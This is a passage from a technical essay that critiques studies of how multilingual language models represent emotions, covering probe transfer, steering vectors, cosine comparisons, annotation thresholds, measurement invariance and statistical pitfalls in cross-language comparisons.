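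Without the maps, a linear classifier identified which of 26 emotions a word belonged to with 68.0% accuracy in English and 68.1% in Chinese, compared with about 4% for guessing. Like the accuracies of the English and Spanish anger probes, each of these was measured within one language. Both are probably inflated, because the researchers had picked words that resembled the label words on certain features, and the classifier seems to have used those same words and features.

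For the steering experiment, Wu and colleagues selected about 40 features per emotion in Gemma and about 4 in Llama. They added these features' vectors to the hidden states while the models wrote English sentences built around 400 neutral words. As they increased the steering strength, a separate emotion classifier scored the target emotion higher.

For Chinese, the paper prints three of Gemma's answers. According to one caption, the vectors came from the English emotion space, which would hint at a shared causal role, but according to another, they were language-specific. In one example, the researchers steered an answer about winning a Nobel Prize towards confusion. The result described loneliness and pain that nobody understands, so the steering darkened the mood without producing the intended emotion. A proper test would be to apply English vectors to hundreds of Chinese prompts and have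 Chinese speakers judge the answers.

### Emotion words without an equivalent

Wu and colleagues had to find a Chinese word for every English category, even where no close one exists. In *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026) studied words that have no close match in another language. They count a word as a lexical gap if the other language has no single word for it, even if a phrase can express it. A familiar example is German *Schadenfreude*, which English speakers must describe as joy at another's misfortune.

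The study used Korean and English adjectives that sound natural in "I am X" and "I feel X", from a dataset that already marks gap words, which have no translation in the other language. There were 19 Korean and 27 English gap words, along with 209 Korean words with an English translation and 235 English words with a Korean one. Even the translatable words don't match one to one, since the 209 Korean words map onto only 157 English ones.

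Jung and colleagues put each word in the sentence "I am X", or its Korean equivalent, and extracted its hidden state from models trained only on English and Korean. They found the most similar word in the other language, which should be closer for a word with a true equivalent than for a gap word, which has none. They repeated this in each direction for 4,000 combinations of model, layer, transformation and random data split.

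Gap words tended to have more distant neighbours than ordinary words in 94% of the combinations for Korean and 97% for English. The direction of the effect is stable, but these percentages overstate the evidence because the same few gap words appear in every combination. A classifier that pooled the distances gave a random gap word a higher score than a random ordinary word 81% of the time for Korean and 76% for English. It flagged 18 of the 19 Korean gap words and 26 of the 27 English ones, missing only "lovesick" in English, but it also flagged many ordinary words.

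Even within a single model, some emotion words align across languages better than others. A study that tests only emotions with close translations will sample the words most likely to align, so its results may not extend to other emotion words.

### What languages have in common

*Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019) examines emotion words in 2,474 spoken languages. It uses colexification, where a language has one word for two related concepts. In Mexican Spanish, for example, *pena* can mean sorrow or embarrassment. The researchers recorded which emotions share words in each language family, and used this to build networks showing which emotions the speakers treat as related.

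The networks differed considerably between language families, though families that were geographically closer had more similar networks. *The Meaning of Emotion* (2019), a summary from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, one of the institutions involved, mentions that even words for "anger" and "fear" vary in meaning. But in every family, the main distinctions were between pleasant and unpleasant emotions and between calm and agitated ones.

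Wu and colleagues' rating test, too, measured valence and arousal, the dimensions on which languages agree most, so its success can't be extended to particular emotions. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so success on both scales doesn't show that English and Chinese share a code for anger.

Psychologists explain the mixture of agreement and variation in two ways. Universalists, such as Paul Ekman, hold that people everywhere have a small set of basic emotions. On this view, people may feel the same emotions even if their languages have words that divide those emotions differently, and a better translation can reduce the mismatch between two labels. Constructionists, such as Lisa Feldman Barrett, hold that the brain builds emotions from concepts that people learn in their culture. If so, people share something more basic, such as feeling good or bad, and "anger" and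 its nearest Chinese translation may not name the same emotion.

The colexification results don't settle the dispute between universalists and constructionists. A universalist can answer that vocabulary is a poor guide to feeling, and a constructionist can answer that valence and arousal are too general to be emotions. A probe wouldn't settle it either, because a language model learns from what people write. If transfer accuracy is 75%, a universalist has reason to look for bad labels or a bad probe, while a constructionist may take 75% as the true extent of the overlap.

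### Measurement invariance

Researchers who translate questionnaires have a method for checking whether both versions measure the same thing. They model a person's answer to each question as

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

A question's loading is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and its intercept is the expected answer from someone whose trait is at zero. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) describes three levels of measurement invariance, each stricter than the last. Configural invariance requires that the same questions go with the same traits in both groups. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025) states that equal loadings are enough to compare how traits relate to each other, but that comparing the groups' average levels also requires equal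 intercepts.

Researchers test each level by forcing the values to be equal and checking how much worse the model fits the data. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) tested English and Chinese versions of a questionnaire about how empathetic people find a technology. On a fit index where 1 is perfect, the score was 0.974 with only the structure in common, 0.971 with equal loadings and 0.964 with equal intercepts. Both drops are smaller than 0.010, a common warning level. The crowdworker questionnaire passed the test for equal loadings but failed the one for equal intercepts.

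Emotion labels can fail in similar ways.

| Level | What it requires of two sets of emotion labels | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Same structure | The label covers the same kinds of feeling | The two labels rank texts differently |
| Same loadings | Swearing, sarcasm and other signs count equally towards the label | They rank some texts differently |
| Same intercepts | Annotators need the same amount of emotion before they apply the label | The ranking holds, but the threshold is wrong |

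Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, show how large these differences can be within English. They trained one model on three emotion datasets, with a separate output layer for each. All three layers received the same hidden states, so any disagreement between them had to come from the texts and labels each layer was trained on.

On the same 2,765 texts, the output trained on the BRIGHTER dataset marked 70.8% as fearful, while the one trained on GoEmotions marked 7.6%. Yet the two ranked the texts in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.897. The gap resembles a difference in intercepts, and much of it comes from how often each dataset uses the fear label. Merging GoEmotions' separate nervousness label with fear barely narrowed the gap, so that label explains little of it.

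For surprise, the outputs trained on BRIGHTER and on XED, a dataset of film subtitles, had a rank correlation of only 0.329. A text about someone bruised but happy about winning scored near the 77th percentile on one and the 5th on the other. Changing the threshold cannot reconcile such different rankings. Öhman and Koufakou note that they ran no formal invariance test, which would need a statistical model of the underlying trait.

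### Different annotators in each language

*SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in emotion detection with data in more than 30 languages. Fluent speakers judged whether most people would think the writer of each text felt anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise. They could choose several emotions and rated the intensity of each from 0 to 3. A text received an emotion label if at least two speakers chose that emotion and its average intensity was above 0.5.

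The same rule applies to every language, but the number of annotators varies. *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), which describes most of these datasets, reports two annotators per text in Tatar, three in Swedish, five in Chinese and between 5 and 30 in English. Suppose half of all readers in each language would see strong anger in a text and the other half none. With two annotators, both must see it, so the text is labelled angry 25% of the time. With three annotators the figure is 50%, and with five it is 81%. The labels therefore have different thresholds in Tatar, Swedish and Chinese, even though readers of all three languages perceive the same anger in this example.

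The label sets differ too. The English data have no disgust label and the Afrikaans data have no surprise label, because too few texts expressed those emotions. The sources include Reddit posts in English, Weibo posts in Chinese and sentences that annotators made up in Hindi, so topic and genre are confounded with language. *Is the Platform Part of the Measurement?* (2026) proposes testing for invariance between platforms, and a comparison of languages could use the same test.

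Differences like these can lower transfer accuracy even when two languages represent an emotion in exactly the same way. Suppose both English and Spanish encode anger as a number a, spread evenly from 0 to 4. If English annotators label a text angry when a is above 1 and Spanish annotators when it is above 2, each language's own probe can reach 100% accuracy. But the English probe mislabels every Spanish text with a between 1 and 2, a quarter of the total, so its transfer accuracy is 75%. Ranking the texts by score would show that only the threshold differs.

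A difference in meaning between the English and Chinese labels can reduce transfer accuracy to chance even when the two languages share a representation. Suppose a model has one number for disgust and another for being fed up, and uses both identically in English and Chinese. Suppose also that the two feelings occur independently, each in half the texts. If the English label follows the first number and the Chinese label follows the second, both probes are perfect in their own language, but transfer accuracy is 50%. A researcher couldn't distinguish this model from one with separate representations using these accuracies alone. Bilingual annotators could resolve the ambiguity by applying one definition of disgust to both sets of texts. Transfer accuracy should then rise to 100% if the representations are shared.

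Thresholds can account for a large part of a model's failure. Öhman and Koufakou trained separate models, and the one trained on subtitles scored 0.023 on BRIGHTER's English texts, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed emotions and false alarms. Choosing new thresholds raised this to 0.562, compared with 0.702 for a model trained on BRIGHTER.

The competition's cross-language results suggest that mismatched labels need not lower scores much. The best Spanish score was 0.849 for systems that could train on Spanish data and 0.831 for those that couldn't. The Chinese scores were 0.709 and 0.689, but the gap was larger for Yoruba, at 0.461 and 0.360. The winning systems adapted large language models that already encoded a good deal of information about emotion words, so the scores provide little evidence about any single internal code. But they make it unlikely that Spanish and Chinese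 annotators used the labels in wholly different ways.

### What six categories can hide

Agreement on six broad labels can also hide differences. Suppose the first number in the hidden state is 1 for sad sentences and 0 for calm ones in both languages. In Chinese, the second number is +1 for grief and −1 for homesickness, while in English it is always 0. A probe for "sadness" uses only the first number, so it transfers perfectly. The model distinguishes two emotions in Chinese that it merges in English, but no test with the label "sadness" could detect this.

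Emotions outside the six categories are even harder to detect. BRIGHTER counts a text that expresses none of the six as neutral, so texts expressing pride or gratitude can get the same label as a weather report. If a model represented pride in completely different ways in English and Chinese, probes trained on these labels could still classify proud sentences as neutral in both languages.

Muhammad and colleagues let annotators choose several emotions for each text and rate their intensity. This avoids forcing each text into a single category, but annotators still can't mark distinctions that the list lacks. Bilingual speakers could relabel a sample with finer categories, including gap words such as "lovesick". Researchers could then check whether hidden states with the same broad label separate into the same finer categories in both languages.

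## Comparing emotion directions taken from different languages

If bilingual annotators apply one definition of anger to English and Spanish texts, the labels mean the same thing in both languages. A researcher can then test for a shared direction by finding the anger direction in each language and computing the cosine between them, but three studies from 2026 that compared such vectors got very different results.

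*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (Radwan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports cosines of 0.47 for English and Spanish, 0.46 for Spanish and French, and only 0.16 for English and French. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) reports cosines from about 0.91 to above 0.99. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.94 to 0.96 for one model and 0.85 to 0.93 for another. The three teams computed different kinds of vector, which accounts for much of the disagreement.

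| | Radwan and colleagues | Laurent and colleagues | Xue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the vector stands for | The main difference among nine emotions | Positive words minus negative words | The task of labelling emotions |
| Texts | Nine stories, with 50 paraphrases of each | Single words with extreme ratings for pleasantness | Prompts with five labelled sentences each |
| Place in the model | Second-to-last layer | Every layer, with cosines averaged over layers | 20 attention heads in Qwen3-8B, 5 in Llama-3.1-8B |
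| Comparison | Pairs of languages | Mostly one language with a pool of eleven | Pairs of languages |

### Probe weights and differences of averages

All three studies built their vectors from averages. Comparing the weights of already trained English and Spanish probes instead can be misleading, because the weights can differ even when the two languages share a code, as in the constructed model that stored emotion as two identical numbers. The weights also depend on variation unrelated to emotion.

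Let s be +1 for joy and −1 for anger, and let n measure an unrelated property, such as how formal a sentence is. Suppose English sentences have the hidden state (s + n, n) and Spanish sentences have (s + n, −n). In both languages, emotion changes only the first number. The average joyful state minus the average angry state is (2, 0) in each language, so the cosine between the two differences is 1.

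The best English probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second number cancels n and leaves s. The best Spanish probe has weights (1, 1), because in Spanish n cancels when the second number is added. The cosine between the two weight vectors is 0, even though emotion moves the hidden state in the same direction in both languages.

Training settings matter too. One common type of linear probe has the weights

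w = (C + λI)⁻¹ d

where d is the difference of averages, C is the covariance matrix (which records how the entries of the hidden state vary together within each emotion), and I is the identity matrix. The researcher chooses λ, a penalty that keeps the weights small, which is a form of regularisation. If n has a variance of 1, the English weights are proportional to (1 + λ, −1) and the Spanish ones to (1 + λ, 1). Their cosine is 0 without a penalty, 0.6 when λ is 1 and 0.98 when λ is 9. The hidden states are the same in all three cases.

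The weights do contain useful information about transfer. The English probe computes s + 2n on Spanish sentences, so it will make mistakes when n is large. Transfer accuracy measures these mistakes directly. The difference of averages is better for testing whether emotion moves the hidden state the same way in both languages, but it also includes everything else that differs between joyful and angry texts, such as topic, and a few entries with very large values can dominate it.

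### An axis from nine stories

Radwan and colleagues wanted an axis of pleasantness to compare with brain recordings, so languages are a small part of their study. They wrote one short story for each of eight emotions and one neutral story. In the anger story, a driver cuts you off in traffic and laughs. A language model then wrote 50 paraphrases of each story.

The researchers took the hidden state at the last token, in the second-to-last layer, and averaged it over the paraphrases of each story, which gave nine vectors. They used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these vectors differ most, and oriented it so that joy scored positive. In Qwen3-4B, a positive English film review scored higher along this direction than a negative one 83% of the time (chance is 50%).

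Radwan and colleagues then translated the stories into Japanese, Arabic and Russian and built new axes from the translations. Qwen3-4B's performance on the reviews fell to chance, which they attribute to the model being centred on English. With mT0-base, a multilingual model, the axes did better than the English baseline in every language tested. Since the reviews are in English, this is evidence that mT0-base has a shared readout for pleasantness. Qwen3-4B's failure is harder to interpret. The model may represent pleasantness along a different direction in Japanese, or the main difference among its nine Japanese vectors may not be pleasantness at all. Testing the Japanese axis on Japanese reviews would help distinguish these explanations.

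The cosines are for Spanish and French, neither of which has a result on the reviews. Radwan and colleagues don't name the model that produced the cosines. If it was mT0-base, the low cosines may be compatible with good transfer, as in the constructed model where a probe transferred perfectly between languages despite a cosine of 0. If it was Qwen3-4B, the low cosines and the failure on the reviews may have the same cause.

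The reported values may not be cosines between vectors. Radwan and colleagues also report a "V-axis cosine" of 0.995 between Qwen3 models of different sizes, but those models' hidden states have different numbers of entries and so have no direct cosine. The 0.995 is probably a correlation between the same texts' scores on each model's axis, and the values for languages might be correlations too.

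If the reported values are cosines, principal component analysis could make them low even when the nine emotions are arranged almost identically in both languages. For example, the emotions might vary in pleasantness and agitation, with variances of 1.1 and 1.0 in English but 1.0 and 1.1 in French. The method would then return the pleasantness direction for English and the agitation direction for French, and the cosine between them would be 0. Across the 14 models that Radwan and colleagues tested, the main direction accounted for 41% to 58% of the variation among the nine vectors, so roughly half lay in other directions.

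Several directions within one language may also carry sentiment information. When the researchers removed the axis from Qwen3-4B's hidden states and trained a new sentiment probe on what remained, the score on the film reviews fell only from 0.909 to 0.907, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Other directions therefore contain nearly all the sentiment information that the axis does. The method could find different directions from English and French stories even if both languages share all of them.

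The choice of layer could also lower the cosines. Xue and colleagues cite research that found language-specific behaviour tends to emerge in later layers, where the model chooses its next word. The middle layers might therefore give higher cosines than the second-to-last layer.

Even so, a cosine of 0.16 is probably not due to chance. Two random directions in a space with 2,560 dimensions, the size of Qwen3-4B's hidden state, typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. But this assumes that all directions are equally likely, which isn't true of real hidden states, so unrelated concepts make a better baseline. Radwan and colleagues used the same method to build axes for 20 other concepts, including sarcasm, urgency and politeness. On average, an axis scored 0.97 on examples of its own concept and 0.83 on examples of the others, with the axis reversed when that raised the score. An axis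 built from Japanese stories could therefore sort English reviews fairly well without being specific to pleasantness.

### Positive and negative words in eleven languages

Laurent and colleagues wanted to control the sentiment of generated text in languages that have little labelled data. They started with a lexicon of English words that people had rated for pleasantness from 0 to 1. They counted words rated above 0.8 as positive and words rated below 0.2 as negative. For other languages, they used automatic translations of the lexicon that keep the English ratings.

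They ran the words through three models, each with 3 or 4 billion parameters, without any surrounding sentence. For each word, they averaged the hidden states over its tokens. At every layer, they then computed

sentiment vector = average over positive words − average over negative words

Laurent and colleagues built one vector from English words and a pooled vector from the deduplicated word lists of eleven languages. To compare the vectors' geometry, they also built separate vectors for German, Chinese, Indonesian and Javanese. In Llama-3.2-3B, the pooled vector had a cosine above 0.99 with the English, German, Chinese and Indonesian vectors, and 0.970 with the Javanese one. The lowest cosine for a pooled vector was 0.937, with Javanese in Qwen3-4B. The researchers interpret these cosines as a sign of a "universal" sentiment axis.

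However, the pooled vector was computed partly from the same words as each single-language vector, so the two vectors in each comparison aren't independent. Even if the eleven languages had vectors of equal length, all at right angles to one another, each would have a cosine of 1/√11, or about 0.30, with their average.

That overlap is too small to explain cosines of 0.94 and above. Laurent and colleagues also compared English and Javanese directly, which avoids the problem, and found cosines of 0.983 in Gemma-3-4B, 0.968 in Llama and 0.912 in Qwen. These are much better evidence than the pooled cosines. They differ sharply from the chance-level result for translated stories in Qwen3-4B, although Laurent and colleagues used the base version of that model and different languages.

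It is less clear what the sentiment vectors contain. To choose which entries of the hidden state to change when steering, Laurent and colleagues trained decision trees to separate positive from negative words and kept only the entries the trees used. Gemma's full sentiment vector reached a length of more than 10,000 in the middle layers, but the length of the kept entries alone was never much above 500. At the layer where the full vector is longest, the kept entries therefore account for at most about (500/10,000)², or 0.25%, of its squared length. The same calculation gives about 0.2% for Qwen and 1% for Llama.

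If the researchers computed the cosines on full vectors, as their description suggests, the values depend almost entirely on entries that the trees did not use. Some of these entries may still encode sentiment, because a tree can leave out an entry that duplicates another. But a few may have large values for unrelated reasons, such as the number of tokens in a word. For example, Qwen's tokenizer splits "abhorrence" into three tokens. If negative words tend to have more tokens than positive ones in both English and Javanese, that difference would make the two vectors more alike. Laurent and colleagues could check this by matching positive and negative words for number of tokens and recomputing the cosines on only the entries that the trees used.

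A high cosine also didn't guarantee that a vector would work in another language. The researchers added the English vector to each model's hidden states while the model continued neutral Javanese sentences, and counted a continuation as a success if it had the intended sentiment and was still in Javanese. The success rate was 37.8% in Gemma, 10.2% in Qwen and 4.7% in Llama, even though the cosine between the English and Javanese vectors was higher in Llama than in Qwen. This may be partly because cosine ignores vector length. In Gemma, the pooled vector was about 2.5 times as long as the Javanese one, and Laurent and colleagues suggest that vectors scaled for English or Chinese push Javanese hidden states too far.

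### Vectors for the task of labelling emotions

Xue and colleagues' function vectors represent a task, whatever emotion a sentence expresses. They come from attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information from one token to another. The researchers built and used them in four steps:

1. They found the heads that carry information about a task. On a simple extraction task unrelated to emotion, they shuffled the answers in the example prompts, so the examples no longer showed what to do. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. They kept the 20 heads with the largest effect in Qwen3-8B and the top 5 in Llama-3.1-8B.
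2. They wrote prompts with five emotion-labelled sentences in one language, followed by an unlabelled sentence. For each chosen head, they averaged the output at the last token over many such prompts.
3. They added these averages together to get that language's function vector.
4. They gave the model a new sentence without examples and added the function vector to its hidden states at several layers.

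The sentences came from the SemEval-2025 competition data and covered five languages. The table shows Qwen3-8B's macro-F1, which is the average of its scores on each emotion. Scores run from 0 to 100, and missed labels and false alarms both lower them. The last column gives the range of macro-F1 across function vectors from all five languages.

| Language of the new sentences | No vector | English vector | Vector from the same language | Range |
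|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 50.5–54.4 |
| German | 16.9 | 44.1 | 41.9 | 41.3–44.1 |
| Chinese | 18.4 | 44.2 | 43.5 | 43.3–44.2 |
| Spanish | 41.4 | 62.4 | 62.8 | 60.3–62.8 |
| Russian | 52.5 | 72.1 | 74.5 | 70.7–74.5 |

A function vector from one language works about as well as a vector from another. Adding a vector raises the scores by 14 to 27 points, while the choice of language changes them by no more than four. English vectors even do slightly better on German than German vectors do, though the advantage shrinks to 43.7 against 43.3 when the prompts contain five to nine examples.

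Xue and colleagues conclude that function vectors capture "language-agnostic" signals relevant to the task. This is reasonable, but it provides little evidence about whether English and German share a representation of anger. The researchers add the same vector to every sentence, whether it is angry, joyful or neutral, so the vector can't contain the information that a particular German sentence is angry. The model still has to get that information from the sentence. It could use entirely separate representations for English anger and German anger, as long as it could turn either one into the answer "anger" when the function vector supplied the task.

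In another experiment, they removed the instruction and listed colours and nations in the prompt alongside the emotions. Without a vector, Qwen3-8B scored 0.5 on German and 0.0 on Chinese. In one case, it answered "yellow" to a sentence about someone whose heart drops. With the English vector, the scores rose to 38.2 and 41.4. The vector apparently makes the model choose from the list of emotions.

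The prompts were also partly in English, even when the sentences were not. In the German templates that Xue and colleagues print, the instruction, the list of emotions and the word "Answer" are in English, and only the sentence to classify is in German. The example prompts used to build the German vector presumably followed this pattern. If so, every function vector comes from the same position in nearly the same English template, just before an English label. The vectors would be similar even if the model handled German and English emotion in unrelated ways.

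Function vectors are also plain averages, so they have the common-mean problem described for Reichman and colleagues' study. Two vectors have a cosine of 0.95 if their common part is about 4.4 times as long as each differing part, even when the differing parts are at right angles to each other. The common part could include the format of the prompt and whatever the chosen heads always output.

Xue and colleagues compare only emotion vectors, so we can't tell how much of the cosine is specific to emotion. They could test this by building a vector for labelling topics, using the same heads and prompt format. If the English emotion and English topic vectors also had a cosine of 0.95, the agreement between languages would be almost no evidence that they share anything specific to emotion. If the cosine were 0.3, the languages would clearly share something about emotion labelling. Adding the topic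 vector to the model would also show how much of the improvement comes from getting the model to answer with a label at all.

Results with examples in the prompt suggest that function vectors leave out some language-specific information. Five English examples raised Qwen3-8B's score on German sentences to 45.2, close to the 44.1 it reached with the English vector. Five German examples raised it to 64.1, but the German vector raised it only to 41.9. The model may learn from German examples how German annotators use the labels, and this information would be lost when the researchers average over many prompts. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because without examples the researchers counted only the first token of the answer, which gave the model less chance to name a second emotion.

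A stricter test would also translate the labels. If a vector built from English sentences and English labels made the model answer *Wut* to angry German sentences in an entirely German prompt, the shared instruction would not depend on English words. This result would still only be evidence about the task, so to compare representations of anger, a researcher would need to average the hidden states for angry sentences separately from the rest.

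### Ceilings and floors for cosines

Interpreting these cosines requires two reference points. The ceiling is the cosine between two vectors for the same emotion in the same language, and the floor is the cosine between vectors for different emotions.

The ceiling is below 1 because every vector comes from a limited sample of texts. For a difference of averages, the expected cosine between two independent samples is roughly

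D² / (D² + 2T/n)

where D is the length of the true difference, T is the variance of the hidden states within each class, added up over all entries, and n is the number of texts in each class. If D² is 1 and T is 50, two samples with 50 texts per class have an expected cosine of about 0.33. With 5,000 texts per class, it is 0.98. Two researchers studying the same model and language could therefore get either value.

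Sample size could explain part of the contrast between the low cosines from stories and the high ones from lexicons. Radwan and colleagues had 50 paraphrases per emotion, but all 50 describe the same event, so they provide much less information than 50 independent texts. When they replaced the stories with alternative sets, the axes' scores for other texts correlated at above 0.93 on average. This is encouraging, but two axes with a low cosine can still rank a small set of texts similarly, so the correlation doesn't provide the ceiling for the cosines.

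Samples from the same dataset also share its topics and style, so a second ceiling should come from comparing directions from different datasets. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) made this comparison for English text in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*. They used tweets, dialogues, descriptions of events and texts written by a language model. For each of six emotions, they paired up to 200 texts expressing it with texts expressing another emotion, and obtained a vector from the differences between the hidden states at the last token.

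From the middle layers on, vectors for the same emotion became similar across datasets, especially for happiness and anger. In Gemma's early layers, similarity was low and some vectors even pointed in opposite directions. The ceiling on similarity therefore depends on the emotion and the layer, and a low cosine between English and Spanish vectors in an early layer could also occur between two English datasets. Laurent and colleagues' average over all layers combines layers with very different ceilings.

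Maheswaran and Desarkar also tested vectors from one dataset on another. A vector was correct when it scored a text with the target emotion higher than a text without it, so chance accuracy was 50%. Vectors from the model-written texts did about as well on the other datasets as those datasets' own vectors, from 3.5 percentage points worse to 8 points better. These accuracies are somewhat inflated because they come from each vector's best layer. The prompt also asked the model to infer the emotion, so the vectors may agree partly because the model was preparing the same answer. A comparison of languages that uses such a prompt needs a ceiling measured with the same prompt.

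The floor for a cross-language match is the cosine between different emotions, which need not be zero. If six emotion vectors have equal lengths and equal angles between them, subtracting their average gives each pair a cosine of −0.2. Real emotions are less evenly spaced. Anger and disgust are both unpleasant, so their vectors may have a high positive cosine, while anger and joy may have a negative one. The strictest floor for anger is therefore its cosine with the closest different emotion in the other language, such as English anger with Spanish disgust.

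Two invented cases show why both reference points matter.

| Vectors compared | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| English anger, from two English samples | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| English anger and Spanish anger | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| English anger and Spanish disgust | 0.05 | 0.45 |

In case A, Spanish anger is almost as close to English anger as a second English sample is. In case B, Spanish anger is barely closer to English anger than Spanish disgust is. Dividing the cosine between languages by the square root of the product of the English and Spanish ceilings corrects for sampling noise. If the two ceilings are equal, the corrected cosine is 0.94 in case A and 0.49 in case B. The correction assumes that the noise in the samples is independent, so translations of the same stories would need separate treatment.

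The three teams already have much of what they need for these comparisons. Xue and colleagues built each function vector with five random selections of examples, so they could compare vectors from two selections within one language. Laurent and colleagues could split their word lists in half for a ceiling. Their lexicon also rates how agitating each word is, so the cosine between the English vector for pleasantness and the Javanese vector for agitation could serve as a floor. Radwan and colleagues could use their alternative sets of stories for a ceiling and translate the stories for some of their other 20 concepts for a floor.

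## Testing one language's probe on another language

Measuring transfer accuracy is a more direct way to find out whether one probe would work in both languages than comparing two emotion directions. For example, an English probe can be applied unchanged to Spanish. With several languages, the transfer accuracies form a matrix with a row for each training language and a column for each test language.

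*The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) is one of the most thorough recent attempts to interpret such a matrix. It tested probes in 17 languages for subject-verb agreement, the rule that makes "the keys are here" correct and "the keys is here" wrong. The results don't show whether languages share a representation of anger, but the problems Rahbar found would affect an emotion study in the same way.

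### Transfer between 17 languages

Rahbar used XGLM-1.7B, a multilingual model that covers all 17 languages. The sentences came in minimal pairs, which are identical except for an agreement error in one of them. For each language, Rahbar took up to 300 pairs, trained a linear probe on the verb's hidden state in the middle layer using 60% of the pairs, and tested it on the rest. Rahbar then applied each language's probe to the other 16 languages, which gave 17 × 16 = 272 results, counting each direction separately.

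Rahbar compared transfer accuracy with the grammatical distance between languages, calculated from a database of language features. English and German are 0.10 apart on this scale, and English and Turkish are 0.49 apart. Transfer accuracy fell as distance grew (r = −0.66), as we would expect if similar languages share more of their representations.

However, the further a language was from the other 16 on average, the less accurate its probe was in its own language too (r = −0.74). In four languages the probe did no better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. It scored 37.5% in Hindi, 43.3% in Urdu, 49.3% in Turkish and 49.7% in Arabic. These are four of the five most distant languages in the sample. The probe for the fifth, Basque, scored 75.5%.

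A shortage of training data doesn't explain the failures, because every language had 180 training pairs except Basque, which had 163. Rahbar suggests three possible causes but can't separate them: XGLM may have seen too little text in these languages, its tokenizer may split their complex word forms badly, or it may represent agreement differently in them. Probes in another layer might have worked. The Hindi result looks more like a mistake, since a probe that is reliably wrong has learned something. Swapped labels or reading the hidden state at the wrong word could cause this. Leaving Hindi out barely changes the correlations.

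### Accuracy at home comes first

If the Turkish probe can't detect agreement errors in Turkish, its score on Finnish can't show whether Turkish and Finnish share a representation of agreement. The four failed probes produced 64 of the 272 results. Another 52 results come from applying a working probe to one of the four languages whose own probes failed. A failure there doesn't settle the question either, because the model may not represent agreement in that language at that point in the network. A success would show that the information was there and that the language's own probe had missed it.

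When Rahbar removed all 116 of these results, the correlation between distance and transfer weakened from −0.66 to −0.47, and the share of the variation in transfer that distance accounts for fell from 43% to 22%. Because this also removed four of the most distant languages and narrowed the range of distances, Rahbar doesn't conclude that broken probes caused half of the original pattern.

A narrower range of distances weakens the correlation between distance and transfer, even if nothing is wrong with the probes. Suppose transfer falls linearly with distance, plus some random variation. If the line and the random variation stayed the same, halving the variance of the distances would weaken a correlation of −0.66 to about −0.53.

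Rahbar tried to separate the two explanations by calculating the correlation for all 2,380 ways of leaving out four languages. Leaving out the four languages whose probes failed weakened it to −0.47, and only two other sets weakened it more. But most of the other sets contain languages near the middle of the sample, so removing them doesn't narrow the range. Only three other sets narrow it as much, and leaving them out gives correlations of −0.46, −0.33 and −0.48, which on average are no stronger than −0.47. We therefore can't tell from this sample how much of the trend comes from bad probes. That would take more languages like Basque, which is distant but has a working probe.

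### Equally reliable probes

To compare transfer across languages, we need probes that all beat chance and work about equally well. This invented matrix for anger, where chance is 50%, shows why beating chance isn't enough.

| Trained on | Tested on English | Tested on Spanish | Tested on Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 88% | 70% |
| Spanish | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Finnish | 66% | 65% | 72% |

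Every transfer score that involves Finnish is low, but this need not mean that Finnish has a separate code. The Finnish probe reaches only 72% on Finnish, which is 22 points above chance. The English probe scores 20 points above chance on Finnish, or 91% of the Finnish probe's margin. On Spanish, it scores 38 points above chance, or 86% of the Spanish probe's 44-point margin. By this measure, English transfers to Finnish at least as well as it does to Spanish. The low scores in the bottom row may only reflect poorly estimated weights in the Finnish probe.

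If probes tend to be less accurate in distant languages, as in Rahbar's sample, transfer accuracy will fall with distance even when every language uses the same emotion representation.

Selectivity doesn't detect this problem. If each probe in the matrix scores 50% on a control task with arbitrary labels, selectivity is 45 points in English, 44 in Spanish and 22 in Finnish, so all three probes detect something real. As Rahbar points out, selectivity supports the claim that a probe measures something, but comparing languages assumes that the probes measure it equally well.

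### Counting languages instead of pairs

A study of many language pairs can easily exaggerate its evidence if it treats the pairs as independent observations. In a second experiment, for example, Rahbar added one language's agreement direction to the model's hidden states while it read another language. The direction strengthened the model's preference for grammatical sentences more than random directions did, and this advantage seemed to shrink as the languages grew more distant (r = −0.22). The trend has a p-value of 0.0006 if the 272 pairs are treated as independent.

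The pairs are not independent, because each language appears in 32 of them. If Turkish is unusual, all 32 of its results shift together. Rahbar therefore shuffled the names of the 17 languages in the table of distances, recalculated the correlation and repeated this 10,000 times. The p-value rose to 0.155, so a trend of that size could easily be due to chance.

The trend in probe transfer passes the same test, because none of the 10,000 shuffles produced a correlation as strong as −0.66. For the 13 languages with working probes, the p-value is 0.025. When Rahbar resampled those 13 languages, the interval for the correlation ran from −0.77 to +0.18, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Treating each language as a separate data point may still overstate the evidence, because some are closely related, such as Hindi and Urdu.

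Many emotion studies cover too few languages for this kind of test. There are only six ways to assign three names to three languages, so a study of three languages can't get a p-value below 1/6. With five languages, the minimum is 1/120. A study of English and Spanish can still measure how well probes transfer between the two, but it can't support a claim about languages in general.

### Ranking and thresholds

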